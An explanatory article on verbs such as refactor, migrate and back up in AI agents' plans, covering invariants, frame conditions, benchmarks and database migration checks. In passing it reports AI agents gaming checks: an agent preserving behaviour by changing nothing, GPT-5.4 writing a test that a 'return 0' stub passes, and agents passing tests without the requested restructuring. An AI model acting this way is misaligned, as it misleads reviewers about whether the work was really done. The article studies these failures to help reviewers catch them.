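# Software verbs with built-in invariants, such as refactor, migrate and back up, in AI-written plans

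## What does it mean for a software verb to carry an invariant?

An AI coding agent plans a programming task and carries it out by running tools, for instance to edit files or execute commands. Many agents write the plan down first so that a person can read it before the work starts. A plan step is one action in the plan, usually a verb with an object, such as "refactor the billing module" or "improve the billing module".

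A step to "refactor" a module and a step to "improve" it could lead to exactly the same edits, but a change in the module's external behaviour would refute only the first. Suppose the module charged a customer €119.00 for an order last week and charges €118.99 for the same order today, because the agent moved a rounding operation while tidying the code. Refactoring usually means restructuring existing code without changing its external behaviour, a definition that also appears in *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents. The missing cent therefore shows that the agent did not refactor the module. The agent may still have improved it, because "improve" sets no limit on what may differ. The new rounding may be better, and comparing the old invoices with the new ones cannot settle whether it is.

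An invariant is a property that must hold after an operation because it held before. A verb carries an invariant if its accepted meaning includes one, so that breaking the invariant means somebody misapplied the verb. Examples are "refactor", "migrate" (move data or code without losing information) and "back up" (make a copy from which one can restore the original). "Improve", "clean up", "modernise" and "fix" don't carry invariants as most people use them.

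### Preconditions, postconditions and frame conditions

The exact vocabulary for such claims goes back to Tony Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). Hoare wrote P{Q}R, now known as a Hoare triple, where Q is a program and the precondition P and postcondition R are statements about the values the program works on. The triple means that if P is true before Q starts, then R will be true when Q completes. Hoare meant it to cover only programs that terminate successfully, so a triple about a data migration doesn't specify what state the database would be in if the migration crashed halfway.

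Hoare's example is a program that divides by repeated subtraction. To divide 17 by 5, it sets a remainder r to 17 and a quotient q to 0. While r is at least 5, it subtracts 5 from r and adds 1 to q. The pair (r, q) goes from (17, 0) to (12, 1), (7, 2) and finally (2, 3). At each stage, 17 = r + 5 × q. By Hoare's rule for loops, if a statement is true before a loop starts and each pass keeps it true, it is still true after any number of passes, even none. Programmers call such a statement a loop invariant. When the loop stops, r is also less than 5, which together with the equation makes "3, remainder 2" the right answer.

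A verb's invariant is a statement that appears in both the precondition and the postcondition of the triple. For example, if the billing module charges €119.00 for an order before the refactoring, it charges €119.00 for that order afterward, and the charge for every other order also stays the same.

A postcondition alone gives weak protection because it specifies only the wanted result. Suppose a procedure's postcondition is that product 12 now costs €10. A program that sets this price and deletes every other product in the catalogue satisfies it. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter argued in *"And nothing else changes"* that specifications written as preconditions and postconditions grow long and hard to change because their writers have no way to express that a procedure changes nothing else. The missing statement is a frame condition, which specifies what an operation leaves unchanged.

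Writing out every frame condition by hand is impractical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that M actions and N properties require almost M × N of them, so a system with 40 operations and 500 properties would need nearly 20,000. Logicians have tried to formalise a default instead, the "common sense law of inertia", which assumes that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. People who read plans apply this default without noticing. Someone who approves "rename the configuration file" assumes that the customer table won't be affected. But this is only the reader's assumption, and a shell command with a careless wildcard can violate it even if every word in the plan looked harmless.

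A frame condition specifies what an operation may not touch, whereas an invariant can hold even if every line it concerns is rewritten. In "Refactor the billing module", the object suggests a frame condition (leave the shipping module alone), and the verb supplies an invariant (the invoices come out the same, however much the billing code changes). An agent that also reformats the shipping code, without changing what that code does, has kept the invariant but broken the frame condition.

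Frames are hard to measure in practice. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 100 large refactorings from open-source projects. To detect unrelated changes, it measures precision, the share of changed lines that match the patterns the refactoring was meant to remove or introduce. Three agents from OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 48% and 50%, and the human developers' own changes scored 48.5%. So a line outside the patterns is often a legitimate part of the job, and the score is better for comparing an agent with a person than for proving that the agent made unrelated changes.

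### Why the invariant is only half of the verb

Each of these verbs has a goal, the change that somebody wants, as well as an invariant. Hoare's division program shows that a program can keep its invariant without reaching its goal. When dividing 17 by 5, it starts with r = 17 and q = 0, so the equation 17 = r + 5 × q is already true. If it stopped there, it would keep the invariant without having divided anything. An operation that does nothing preserves every invariant, so checking the invariant alone cannot show that anyone did the work.

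In their survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) note that an agent asked to refactor a program may preserve its behaviour by leaving it unchanged, but still fail to perform the requested transformation. They treat preservation and transformation as separate criteria, either of which can be met without the other.

Thillen and colleagues score the invariant and the requested change separately, then multiply the two scores. The first score is 1 if the project's test suite shows no major regression and 0 if it does. The second is the share of static rules that the new code satisfies, where each rule checks for a pattern in the source text that should have appeared or disappeared. The benchmark includes only rules that the original code fails, so an empty submission satisfies none of them and gets 1 × 0 = 0. An agent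 that makes every requested change but breaks the tests also gets zero, since its score is 0 × 1.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI benchmark that includes 70 refactoring tasks, shows how much the second factor matters. If tests had been the only criterion, every model would have passed 60–80% of the tasks. The benchmark also required the agent to restructure the code as requested and remove the old definitions. With that requirement added, the best system, Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's own tool, passed 48.6%. A language model graded that part against checklists written by human experts, so the exact figure depends somewhat on the judge. But the gap between passing the tests and passing the checklist was roughly 15–40 points, which is too wide to blame on the judge alone.

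The same benchmark includes a test that a function could pass by doing nothing. Raghavendra and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to write tests for a function that processes incoming mail in an open-source document manager. The model wrote a test in which the messages had already been seen, and checked that the function returned 0, that it made no calls to the mailbox, and that two messages were still there. When the benchmark replaced the whole body of the function with "return 0", the test still passed. The reference solution used scenarios in which the function has to mark messages as read, delete them or move them, so the altered function failed. Agents also made the opposite mistake, often testing what a function should do but rarely what should stay unchanged.

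"Optimise" means making code faster while keeping its results the same, and code can do one without the other. In *FrontierRefactor* (2026), a benchmark in which agents restructure code to make it faster, passing the functional tests had almost no correlation with achieving a verified speed-up (rank correlation 0.042 across 60 tasks). The new code ran slower than the old in 208 submissions (19.3%), which checking only for unchanged results would have missed.

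Some verbs also specify the invariant much more precisely than the goal. "Refactor the billing module" fixes what must not change but leaves the new structure up to the agent. Thillen and colleagues gave agents the same refactorings in two forms, a detailed description of about 1,900 characters and a bare focus area of about 38. GPT-5.2, the best of the five agents, scored 69.6% with the first and 7.9% with the second. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, which rewards agreement with the refactoring one human team chose, even though other good choices exist. Still, a plan step such as "refactor the billing module so that all tax rules live in one file" lets a reviewer check both the invariant and the goal, while the shorter version states only the invariant.

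### Ten verbs

The nearest thing to an official vocabulary of software verbs is Microsoft's *Approved Verbs for Windows PowerShell Commands*, which lists the verbs that programmers should use to name commands in PowerShell, Microsoft's language for administering computers. Most of its definitions give the verb's goal and leave out any invariant. "Optimize" means to increase the effectiveness of a resource. "Backup" means to store data by replicating it, with no mention of getting the data back, although an earlier Microsoft list (2006) paired the verb with "Restore". "Migrate" appears only under "Move", as a synonym to avoid. The clearest invariant in the list is in the definition of "Expand", which returns compressed data to its original state.

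The table below therefore follows ordinary engineering usage, and its last column marks where that usage is disputed. A checksum, which appears in several rows, is a short number that a program computes from a file's contents. If two files have different checksums, their contents differ.

| Verb | What changes | What must stay the same | What would show a violation | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
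| Refactor | Internal structure of the code | Observable behaviour | An input to which old and new code respond differently | Yes: whose observations count, and whether any tidying qualifies |
| Rename | A name | The thing named, and every reference to it | A caller or script that uses the old name and now fails | Partly: when outsiders rely on the old name |
| Move | Location | The content, in exactly one place | A different checksum, a leftover original, a dead link | Partly: whether permissions and dates belong to the content |
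| Copy | A second instance appears | The original, and the match between the two | Different checksums | Partly: as for "move" |
| Port | Platform or programming language | Behaviour | The same input with different results on the two platforms | Yes: many ports drop features or adopt local conventions |
| Migrate | The system, schema or format that holds the data or code | Information: one can reconstruct the old data from the new | A record or value that nobody can recover | Yes: many database tools use the word for any schema change, including deleting a column |
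| Back up | A copy appears | Recoverability: one can restore the original state after losing the original | A restore that fails or yields different data | Yes: some people call any copy a backup |
| Roll back | The current state gives way to an earlier one | Whatever held at that earlier point | A difference from the earlier state | Yes: whether newer data should survive |
| Compress losslessly | Size and encoding | Every bit, after expansion | A difference between the original and the expanded file | No, though plain "compress" is ambiguous |
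| Optimise | Speed, memory use or cost | Results | Different results for the same input | Yes: some engineers accept approximate results |

The evidence in the fourth column can show that an invariant was broken, but it usually can't show that the invariant held. One differing invoice is enough to refute a refactoring, but the next invoice could still differ after a thousand have matched. This is barely a problem for copying and lossless compression, because a program can compare the whole original with the whole result. Refactoring, porting and optimising usually involve too many possible inputs to try them all.

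To "move" data between two disks, a program copies it and then deletes the original. The invariant is that the data always exists intact on at least one disk, and it holds throughout only if the program compares the copy with the original before deleting anything.

"Roll back" differs from the other verbs because its invariant refers to an earlier moment, not the moment just before the operation. Engineers use the term both for restoring an earlier database and for restoring only an earlier version of the program. If a faulty release went out on Monday and customers placed 300 orders before anyone noticed, restoring Sunday's database erases those orders, while restoring only Sunday's program keeps them.

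### What the person approving the plan has agreed to

A person approving a plan often has little to go on besides its wording. In one of the set-ups that Thillen and colleagues tested, an agent drafts a plan and a new run of the same agent carries it out. The human refactorings in their benchmark changed about 92 files and 2,600 lines on average. Nobody can foresee edits on that scale from a page of plan steps, but an approver can know from the plan's verbs what they could later object to. Approving "refactor the billing module" means accepting some risk to the structure of the code but none to the invoices, so the approver can insist that someone compare old and new invoices before the change goes live. If the plan says "improve the billing module" instead, the approver has let the agent decide which invoices may change.

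The verbs also determine whether the steps of a plan fit together. Under Hoare's rule for sequences, two programs run in order give the intended result if the first establishes exactly what the second requires. In the plan "back up the customer database, then migrate it", the migration is safe to attempt if a restorable copy exists. The first step establishes this if "back up" means making a copy from which someone can restore the database. If it means only replicating some files, which is all that Microsoft's definition requires, the migration begins without its precondition established, even though the plan's wording is the same.

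An agent can write "refactor" in its plan and still change the invoices, so the verb helps the approver only if someone checks the work. Raghavendra and colleagues advise teams that deploy coding agents to keep code review, audit logs and human approval gates, even for agents that score well on their benchmark. For the disputed verbs, the approver also needs another clause in the plan. "Migrate the customer table" commits the agent to little until the plan names the columns, if any, that the agent may drop.

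## What does "refactor" promise?

Programmers were refactoring before the word had a strict meaning. In *Refactoring's Original Sin*, Foote recalls exploring the code of Smalltalk, an early object-oriented programming system, in Ralph Johnson's research group at the University of Illinois in the late 1980s. By analogy with factoring numbers, programmers there described reworked code as "better factored" than the old code, and called the work itself refactoring. Refactoring often left the code's behavior unchanged, but programmers typically did it to prepare for a later change in behavior, and nobody treated it as a separate activity.

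Agile Alliance's glossary entry *Refactoring* credits William Opdyke with coining the term in a 1990 paper with Johnson. In *The Roots of Refactoring* (2011), Foote writes that he too had believed this paper was the first to print the word, until Bill Wake pointed him to page 181 of Leo Brodie's *Thinking Forth* (1984), a book about the programming language Forth. Opdyke and Johnson added the invariant. They wanted to catalogue changes that improve a program without altering how it works, so that they could study such changes formally and perhaps automate them.

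### The conditions Opdyke set

Opdyke's doctoral thesis, *Refactoring Object-Oriented Frameworks* (1992), describes 26 small refactorings, such as renaming a variable or deleting a class that nothing refers to, and three large ones built from them. Each refactoring has preconditions, and Opdyke claims that it preserves behaviour only if they hold.

He also defines behaviour, requiring that the program produce the same outputs from the same inputs before and after the refactoring. He asks the reader to imagine a circle around the affected parts of the program. Anything inside the circle may change, as long as the results look the same from outside it.

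Opdyke's programs consist of classes, which bundle data with the functions that work on it. A subclass inherits the variables and functions of its superclass. While building a prototype, he found that refactoring easily breaks seven properties unless somebody checks for them:

1. Each class has at most one direct superclass, which is not also one of its own subclasses.
2. No two classes share a name.
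3. Within a class, no two variables or functions share a name.
4. A subclass doesn't redefine a variable that it inherits.
5. If a subclass redefines an inherited function, the new version accepts and returns the same types of value.
6. Every value that the program assigns to a variable has a type the variable accepts.
7. References and operations have the same meaning as before, by the test of equal inputs and equal outputs.

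A compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, can catch violations of the first six but may miss the seventh. Opdyke's example is a renaming, retold here with billing names. The class Document has a function "total", which its subclass Invoice inherits. Invoice also has its own functions "subtotal", which leaves out the tax, and "print", which calls the inherited "total". If somebody renames "subtotal" to "total", the program still compiles, but "print" now calls the renamed function, and the customer receives an invoice without tax. Even a renaming therefore needs a check that the new name isn't already in use further up the hierarchy.

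Opdyke showed that for a few refactorings, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the preconditions hold, so a safe tool has to refuse some refactorings that would have preserved behaviour. He also excluded programs that depend on the size or layout of objects in memory. Moving a variable from one class to another changes the size of the objects, and a program that measures them may behave differently. Opdyke argued that most object-oriented programs don't do this and that programmers generally consider it bad style. That is a reasonable defence, but it means that even the strictest definition of refactoring excluded some programs from the start.

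### Fowler's definition and its misuse

Martin Fowler's 1999 book *Refactoring* brought the word to ordinary programmers. *Definition Of Refactoring* (Fowler, 2004) repeats the book's two definitions. The noun means a change to the internal structure of software that makes it easier to understand and cheaper to modify "without changing its observable behavior". The verb means to restructure software through a series of such changes, again without changing its observable behavior.

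Fowler kept Opdyke's invariant and added a purpose, but he dropped the formal preconditions. *A Field Study of Refactoring Challenges and Benefits* (Kim, Zimmermann and Nagappan, 2012) points out that the 72 kinds of change in Fowler's catalogue don't necessarily preserve behaviour, which is why Fowler recommends writing tests first. Opdyke's tool was meant to rule out a mistake before making the edit, whereas Fowler's programmer makes a small edit, runs the tests and undoes the edit if something broke.

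Five years after the book came out, Fowler complained in *Refactoring Malapropism* (2004) that people used the word for any restructuring. If somebody's system is broken for a couple of days while they are "refactoring" it, he wrote, they are almost certainly doing something else. A real refactoring leaves the system broken for a few minutes at most. He also objected to "refactoring" a document, because he couldn't see how to refactor something without well-defined behaviour. He admitted that he might be "fighting a losing game", but he still says on his current site that refactoring "isn't another word for cleaning up code".

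Fowler's definition of "refactor" thus restricts how the code is changed as well as the result. An agent that deletes a 2,000-line module and writes a new one in a single pass has restructured the code, but it hasn't refactored it in Fowler's sense, even if every output matches. This matters to a reviewer because it's much easier to find the step that went wrong when the steps are small and each one has been tested.

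Programmers also kept arguing about the more basic question of whether refactoring changes behaviour. Keogh (2005), in *Refactoring – an (amateur) etymology*, described a fairly heated debate about it in an online group for Extreme Programming, the method that had adopted refactoring a few years earlier. She looked for an answer in an online dictionary, which had no entry for "refactor".

### What programmers mean by it

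Kim and colleagues sent a survey to 1,290 engineers at Microsoft who had used some form of "refactor" in the comments on their code changes during the previous two years, and 328 took part. When asked to define refactoring, 78% described a change that improves some aspect of the program, such as its readability, maintainability or performance, but 46% didn't mention preserving behaviour, semantics or functionality. One engineer defined it only as "Rewriting code to make it better in some way", which doesn't distinguish refactoring from any other improvement to code. Another knew the strict meaning but said that, in practice, people usually refactor while adding features or fixing bugs.

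Engineers who left the invariant out of a short answer may still have accepted it. In the same survey, 77% named subtle bugs and regressions (faults in things that used to work) as a risk of refactoring, so most of these engineers probably did expect existing behaviour to survive. The sample came from one company, and about three quarters of those invited didn't reply. But the researchers had picked people who used the word in their own work, and who therefore probably knew its meaning better than most. Kim and colleagues also cite a later argument by Johnson, who had supervised Opdyke's thesis, that a refactoring preserves some behaviour but not every aspect of it.

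The labels programmers put on their changes don't settle what "refactor" promises either. Conventional Commits is a specification for the messages attached to commits, the saved sets of changes in a project's history. It ties the labels "feat", for a new feature, and "fix", for a repaired bug, to Semantic Versioning, a numbering scheme that shows users how risky an update is. Projects may use other labels, such as "refactor", but the specification doesn't require them, and by themselves they have no effect on the version number. An author can also mark a commit of any type as a breaking change, meaning a change to a public interface that can stop existing callers from working, so a "refactor" commit can break callers and still follow the specification.

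Projects define "refactor" for themselves. The *Conventional Commits specification quick reference* for the software library libpointmatcher applies it to any code change that neither fixes a bug nor adds a feature. This definition includes no invariant, so it would cover a change that lowered every invoice by one cent, as long as that wasn't a bug fix or a feature. Flowing Code's *Conventional Commits* uses "style" for trivial changes that preserve logic, structure and behaviour, and "refactor" for more complex changes, including ones that may break callers. In that project, the invariant is part of "style", not "refactor", so anyone who sees "refactor" in the history should be more careful.

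The essay *Refactoring: strong vs weak* sorts these uses into two senses. In the strong sense, a refactoring changes how the code is expressed but not how it works, just as a mathematician can rewrite x = 2y + 2z as x = 2(y + z). Programming editors offer such refactorings as menu commands, and programmers often don't rerun the tests afterwards. Perhaps they should, since Kim and colleagues cite research that found dozens of bugs in these tools. In the weak sense, how the code works may change as long as it still meets its requirements, so a complete rewrite could also count as refactoring.

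The weak sense is hard to apply because requirements are vague. Suppose a program has to "create an empty file", and two lines of code create a file and immediately close it. A programmer replaces them with one call to a function that writes a given text to a new file, and passes it an empty text. The programmer doesn't know that this function begins every file with a hidden marker that identifies the text encoding. The program still meets the requirement if "empty" means "without any text", but not if it means "zero bytes long". A test based on the first meaning would pass either way.

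Most refactoring is probably of the weak, manual kind. The engineers in the Microsoft survey estimated that they did 86% of their refactoring by hand, and about half never used the automated tools. An AI agent that edits files as text also works without a tool that checks Opdyke's preconditions.

### Whose observations count?

Fowler's phrase "observable behavior" doesn't settle such cases because it doesn't name an observer. In The Code Whisperer's *What is refactoring?* (2022), a programming trainer lists three things it could mean: behaviour as seen by one specific observer, by all possible observers together, or by reasonable observers. Fowler very probably meant reasonable observers. A beginner who takes the phrase to cover all possible observers concludes that refactoring is impossible, because almost any code change alters something somebody could detect.

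An agent can restructure a billing module so that every invoice keeps the same items and totals, and still cause failures. Suppose the new version takes three seconds instead of one, so a web shop that gives up after two seconds can no longer take orders. It also needs more memory than its small server has. An error message changes from "tax code not found" to "unknown tax code", and a script that searches the log for the old words stops raising alarms. The old version listed the items on each invoice alphabetically, and the warehouse had arranged its shelves to match, though nobody had documented the order. The new version lists them in a different order, so the invoices no longer match the shelves.

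In *The Role of Refactorings in API Evolution*, Dig and Johnson took refactoring to preserve functional behaviour, meaning the observable outputs for a given set of inputs. They ignored differences in speed and memory use, though they conceded that this might not suit embedded systems, the computers inside cars and other machines. They compared two major releases of each of four Java systems and classified by hand the changes to the API (application programming interface, the part of a library that other people's programs call) that broke existing applications. Refactorings made up 84%, 81%, 90% and 97% of the breaking changes in the four systems.

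That result is possible because whether a change preserves behaviour depends on whose code is considered. When a library's developers rename a function and update every call to it in their own code, its behaviour stays the same for them, but a customer's application that still uses the old name fails. Dig and Johnson point out that such a change is a refactoring for the developers but not for their customers. Even a bug fix can break an application if its programmers had worked around the bug.

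*Software Engineering at Google* describes Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. Under this law, once an interface has enough users, its documented contract no longer matters, because "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody". The law is a generalisation from experience, but Google's engineers describe it as a dominant factor whenever they change software over time.

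Their standard case is the hash table, a structure that stores items for fast lookup and returns them in no obvious order. eaftan explains in *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* that Java's documentation explicitly guarantees no order, but the order stayed the same for years at a time. Programmers came to rely on it by accident, for example with a test that passed only because another test always ran first. When Java 7 changed the order, the testing framework JUnit fixed the order of its tests to match the old behaviour. Google instead randomised the order in its own version of Java so that nobody could rely on it again. But according to Google's book, some code elsewhere now uses random hash order as a crude source of random numbers, and would break if the randomness were removed.

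Preserving all observable behaviour would also rule out some ways of making programs faster. In *Performance Tip of the Week #93*, Kennelly (2025) writes that changing observable but unspecified behaviours can be a large source of optimisation opportunities. An engineer who had to keep hash order fixed forever would miss such opportunities.

So "refactor" makes a definite promise only relative to a named set of observers. The trainer at The Code Whisperer comes close to this by defining a refactoring as a change that preserves enough observable behaviour "to satisfy the project community". This works well for a team whose members can ask each other whether they are satisfied, but it's too loose for a plan, because the approver has to judge the step before anyone has seen the result, and an agent can't be expected to guess that the warehouse depends on alphabetical order. Hyrum's law is less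 of an obstacle than it first appears, since it concerns interfaces with very many users. A billing module inside one company may have five or six observers, and somebody can list them.

### Is moving the rounding a refactoring?

A shop sells three items at €0.99 each with 20% tax. The billing module calculates and rounds the tax on each item in a loop, so €0.198 becomes €0.20 and the tax on three items is €0.60. To simplify the code, an agent changes it to add up the prices first and calculate the tax once. The tax is now 20% of €2.97, or €0.594, which rounds to €0.59, so the customer pays €3.56 instead of €3.57.

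The simplification looks like the algebra in the strong sense of refactoring. Without rounding, 20% of each price added together is exactly 20% of the sum. But rounding three numbers and adding them doesn't always give the same result as adding them and rounding once, and the difference depends on the order:

| Order | Tax, rounded per item | Tax, rounded on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 items at €0.99 | €0.40 | €0.40 |
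| 3 items at €10.00 | €6.00 | €6.00 |
| 3 items at €0.99 | €0.60 | €0.59 |
| 3 items at €1.02 | €0.60 | €0.61 |
| 1,000 items at €0.99 | €200.00 | €198.00 |

If every price is a multiple of five cents, the two methods always agree, because 20% of five cents is exactly one cent. Both versions would therefore pass a test suite that used only such prices, like €10.00, however many tests it contained.

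By Opdyke's definition the change is not a refactoring, because the same input gives a different output. It isn't one by Fowler's definition either, because customers can observe what they pay. In the weak sense, the answer depends on what the shop requires. If the requirement is just "charge 20% tax, to the nearest cent", both versions meet it and the agent has refactored. If the shop requires rounding per item, the agent has introduced a bug. If it requires rounding on the total, the old code was wrong and the agent has fixed a bug, and Agile Alliance lists bug fixing among the things that refactoring does not mean. Under libpointmatcher's wording, the "refactor" label fits best when the requirement is vague, because the change is then neither a fix nor a feature.

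Other code may also depend on the old behavior. Suppose the shop's refund function still calculates tax per item. A customer who returns the three items one at a time gets back €0.20 of tax each time, or €0.60 in all, after paying only €0.59. This happens even though nobody edited the refund function and no line of it is wrong.

An approver can avoid this argument if the plan states what must stay the same and what may change, for example: "Refactor the tax calculation. Every amount on every invoice and refund stays the same to the cent; log wording and running time may change." Moving the rounding is then clearly outside the step. If the agent thinks rounding on the total would be better, it can propose that as a separate step, and someone who knows the shop's tax rules can decide.

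Foote regrets this kind of separation because he thinks treating refactoring as a distinct phase made it look like an optional luxury, when it should be part of all programming. He may well be right about people editing their own code, and 46% of the engineers in the Microsoft survey said they refactor while fixing bugs and adding features. But people editing their own code know which edits are meant to change the results, while someone approving an agent's plan doesn't know unless the plan keeps those edits in separate steps from the refactoring.

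## What does "migrate" promise, and how can data loss be detected?

The plan step "migrate billing" could mean moving the invoices into a new database, rewriting the billing module in another programming language, or moving the running billing service to other servers. Each job has its own invariant, and an agent can preserve one while breaking another.

Migrating data has to preserve enough information to reconstruct the old data from the new, whether the data moves to a new store or only to a new schema, the set of tables and columns that a database uses. Migrating code to another language or library version has to preserve behaviour, as refactoring does, and the plan has to name the observers for the same reason. For example, 7 / 2 gives 3 in Python 2 and 3.5 in Python 3, so a program's results can change without any edits to its code. Migrating a running service has to keep it available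 to customers.

A migration plan should quantify any loss of availability, because almost every move interrupts something. Stripe, a payments company, moves data between database servers while its customers are taking payments. During the switch, which takes less than two seconds, the old server rejects requests, but all of them succeed when the applications retry. An approver might well accept that interruption if the plan discloses it.

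One project can combine all three jobs. When Uber moved its trip data out of the PostgreSQL database system, its engineers had to change the trip identifiers everywhere, copy the old rows and rewrite every query while the system was live. They listed "Validation, validation, validation, and validation!" as the last milestone.

### When does a migration lose nothing?

If s is the state of the old database and f is the migration, the new database is f(s). The migration loses no information if there is a reverse operation g such that g(f(s)) = s for every valid state s.

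This is the same as requiring that two different old states never produce the same new state, because g couldn't return both. Suppose a shop merges its first-name and last-name columns into one. The first name "Anna Maria" with the last name "Lopez" becomes "Anna Maria Lopez", but so does "Anna" with "Maria Lopez", and no rule can tell them apart afterwards. If the migration also stored the length of each first name, g could split the names correctly.

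The condition requires g to work for every valid state, not only for the database that exists today. Otherwise, somebody could write a g that ignores the new database and prints a saved copy of the old one. That g would pass even if the migration had deleted everything. Only valid states count, so if the shop has never allowed names longer than 30 characters, a column that cuts names at 30 loses nothing.

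Database researchers call a specification of f a schema mapping. Arenas (2009), in *Composition and Inversion of Schema Mappings*, describes the inverse of a mapping as a way to bring data back to the source after an exchange. Many mappings have no inverse. *Algebraic Model Management* (2023) gives the example of projection, which typically can't be inverted because it discards the data in some columns.

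*Relational to RDF Data Migration by Query Co-Evaluation* (2024) works through a round trip for a table of two people, Alice aged 20 and Bob aged 30. The migration turns the table into RDF, which stores each fact as a triple, such as "person 1, age, 20". Queries on the triples then rebuild a table. Each original row matches exactly one rebuilt row, so the round trip neither lost nor added information.

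However, a migration can do harm without losing any data. Suppose a script accidentally runs twice and stores every invoice twice. A suitable g could recover the old data by deleting the duplicates, but the shop may now bill every customer twice.

### Keeping the programs working too

In *Refactoring Databases*, Ambler and Sadalage (2006) applied refactoring to databases and promised improvements "without changing semantics". Agile Data's *Database Refactoring*, Ambler's online account of the technique, defines a database refactoring as a simple schema change that improves the design "while retaining both its behavioral and informational semantics". Retaining behavioural semantics means that code using the schema does the same job as before, and retaining informational semantics means that the data keeps its meaning for the people who use it.

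The second requirement is looser than g(f(s)) = s. If a migration strips the spaces and brackets from phone numbers, nobody can reconstruct the old punctuation, but the numbers still mean the same thing. Ambler adds that the semantics need to survive only "in a practical manner", so a plan has to specify whether punctuation matters.

Ambler's example is a column called FirstDate, which holds a customer's date of birth but an employee's date of hire. To split it, the team writes a script that checks each person's type and copies the date into a new BirthDate or HireDate column. This keeps the information, but the team also has to update all the code that used FirstDate to keep the behaviour.

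The split is meant to let one person be both a customer and an employee. Once somebody is both, the new table holds two dates for them and the old column has room for only one. The original migration lost nothing, but moving back would now lose a date. So a plan that offers to reverse a migration should specify the point after which reversing it would lose data.

In 2023 Ambler removed data repairs from his list of database refactorings because many of them change what the data means. If an agent's plan includes filling in missing countries while moving the customer table, that repair belongs in a separate step, like the rounding fix in the billing module.

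### Listing what may go

Many migrations drop data on purpose, for example because nobody uses a column any more or the law requires the company to delete it. In *Verifying Equivalence of Database-Driven Applications*, Wang, Dillig and colleagues (2017) studied the history of 100 web applications written with Ruby on Rails, a framework that records each schema change. The average application had been through about 28 schema changes, and 62% had deleted a table or column at least once. A rule against ever deleting a column would therefore be unrealistic, though the figure doesn't measure how often data disappeared, because some of those columns may have been empty or duplicated elsewhere.

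The definition can allow for planned deletions. Let p(s) be the old database without the items that the plan lists as exceptions, and require g(f(s)) = p(s). A plan step could then read: "Migrate the customer table to the new schema. Drop the fax number. Every other value must be recoverable from the new table." The agent would break its promise by losing a phone number, but not by losing a fax number.

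An exception can also be a rate. Uber moved more than a trillion ledger entries to a new store and required at least 99.99% of them to be complete and correct, as measured on live requests. It also set an upper bound of 99.9999%, above which its engineers wouldn't look for further errors, partly because of the time needed to check. Confirming 99.9999% takes about 100 million comparisons, or a little over a day at 1,000 per second, and confirming one more nine would take 12 days. At 99.9999%, slightly more than a million records could still be corrupt, but Uber judged that the savings from the project outweighed the possible cost. An approver can see from such a rate how many records may be wrong but not which ones, so it's a poor fit for a table in which a few rows matter far more than the rest.

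### Twelve names that lost their endings

Suppose a shop with 1,000 customers shortens its name column from 50 characters to 30. Twelve names are longer than 30 characters, including "Northern Regional Hospital Trust, Leeds" and "Northern Regional Hospital Trust, York". Both are cut to "Northern Regional Hospital Tru", so no function can recover the two original names from the new column.

Databases often refuse to store a value that is too long, but a migration script can easily bypass this check by explicitly converting the value to a shorter type. In the PostgreSQL mailing list post *CAST truncates without warning*, Mike G asked whether converting 22 characters of text to a 20-character type should produce a warning. Tom Lane, one of PostgreSQL's main developers, answered that it shouldn't, because the SQL standard requires the database to cut the text silently when the conversion is explicit.

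Migration tools can do the same. Amazon's AWS Database Migration Service has a "limited" mode for large objects such as documents and images. The user sets a maximum size, and the tool cuts anything larger and writes a warning to a log file. AWS recommends this mode whenever possible because it is much faster. It also provides queries that find the longest value in a column, so users can choose a safe limit. The shop could run a similar query before changing anything and stop the migration if the result is above 30.

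After the migration, the shop can compare the old table with the new one. Google Cloud's *Validate your data migration* recommends comparing row counts, random rows, column totals and checksums of each row, and CockroachDB's *Validation Strategy* has a similar list. The table below adds full comparison and round trips, and orders the checks roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | Result for the 12 cut names | An error it can miss |
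|---|---|---|
| Row count | Passes, 1,000 against 1,000 | Any change inside a row |
| Column totals | The number of names matches, but their total length doesn't | Two customers' balances swapped |
| Comparison of 50 random rows | Passes about 54% of the time | Most rare errors |
| Checksum of every row | Fails for 12 rows | Very little, but it doesn't show what changed |
| Full comparison | Fails, and shows the 12 pairs of names | Anything the comparison itself cuts or converts |
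| Round trip | Fails, because 12 names don't come back | A mistake that the reverse step undoes |

The sample misses the damage only if all 12 cut names are among the 950 rows it leaves out. The probability of this is 950/1000 × 949/999 × … × 939/989, or about 0.54. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one cut name, the shop would need to compare about 220 rows, more than a fifth of the table. In a table of a million rows with 12 cut names, a sample of 50 would miss them all more than 99.9% of the time. Sampling works well for mistakes that affect many rows, such as a date format that a script misread everywhere.

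Column totals reveal data loss only if somebody chooses the right total. If a migration truncates names, counting them or finding the first and last in alphabetical order would probably not reveal the loss. Adding up their lengths would, but only somebody who already suspected truncation would think to do that.

With validation switched on, AWS Database Migration Service compares each source row with its counterpart in the new database. This takes extra time and adds load to both databases. It also needs a primary key, a column or set of columns that identifies each row, and it can't compare a record that is constantly changing. According to AWS's *Data validation task settings*, validation is off by default, so an agent that accepts the default settings migrates the data without comparing it.

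The comparison can also find differences that need a human decision. A sample report from AWS shows a value of 0.110106036 in one database and 0.110106044 in the other. That might not matter for a temperature, but it could matter for an exchange rate. Users can add rules to the check that allow certain differences, such as treating an invisible "null" character in the old data as a space. Each rule is another exception to the promise, so the plan should list it too.

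A full comparison can still miss all 12 names. If the script that compares the tables first cuts the old names to 30 characters, perhaps because the agent copied that line from its migration script, every pair will match. The AWS tool has a legitimate setting with the same effect. To validate large objects that were migrated in limited mode, users have to set the size that validation examines to the same limit. Validation then skips any data beyond that limit, so a pass means only that the part the tool kept is correct.

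A round trip avoids this trap by rebuilding the old table from the new one alone and comparing it with the original in full. It is especially useful when the schemas differ so much that rows don't correspond one to one. But it can miss errors that preserve the information and change how the software behaves. For example, if the migration writes €119.00 as 11900 in a column that the billing module reads as euros, the reverse script can divide by 100 and recover every amount, but a customer who owes €119 will be billed €11,900.

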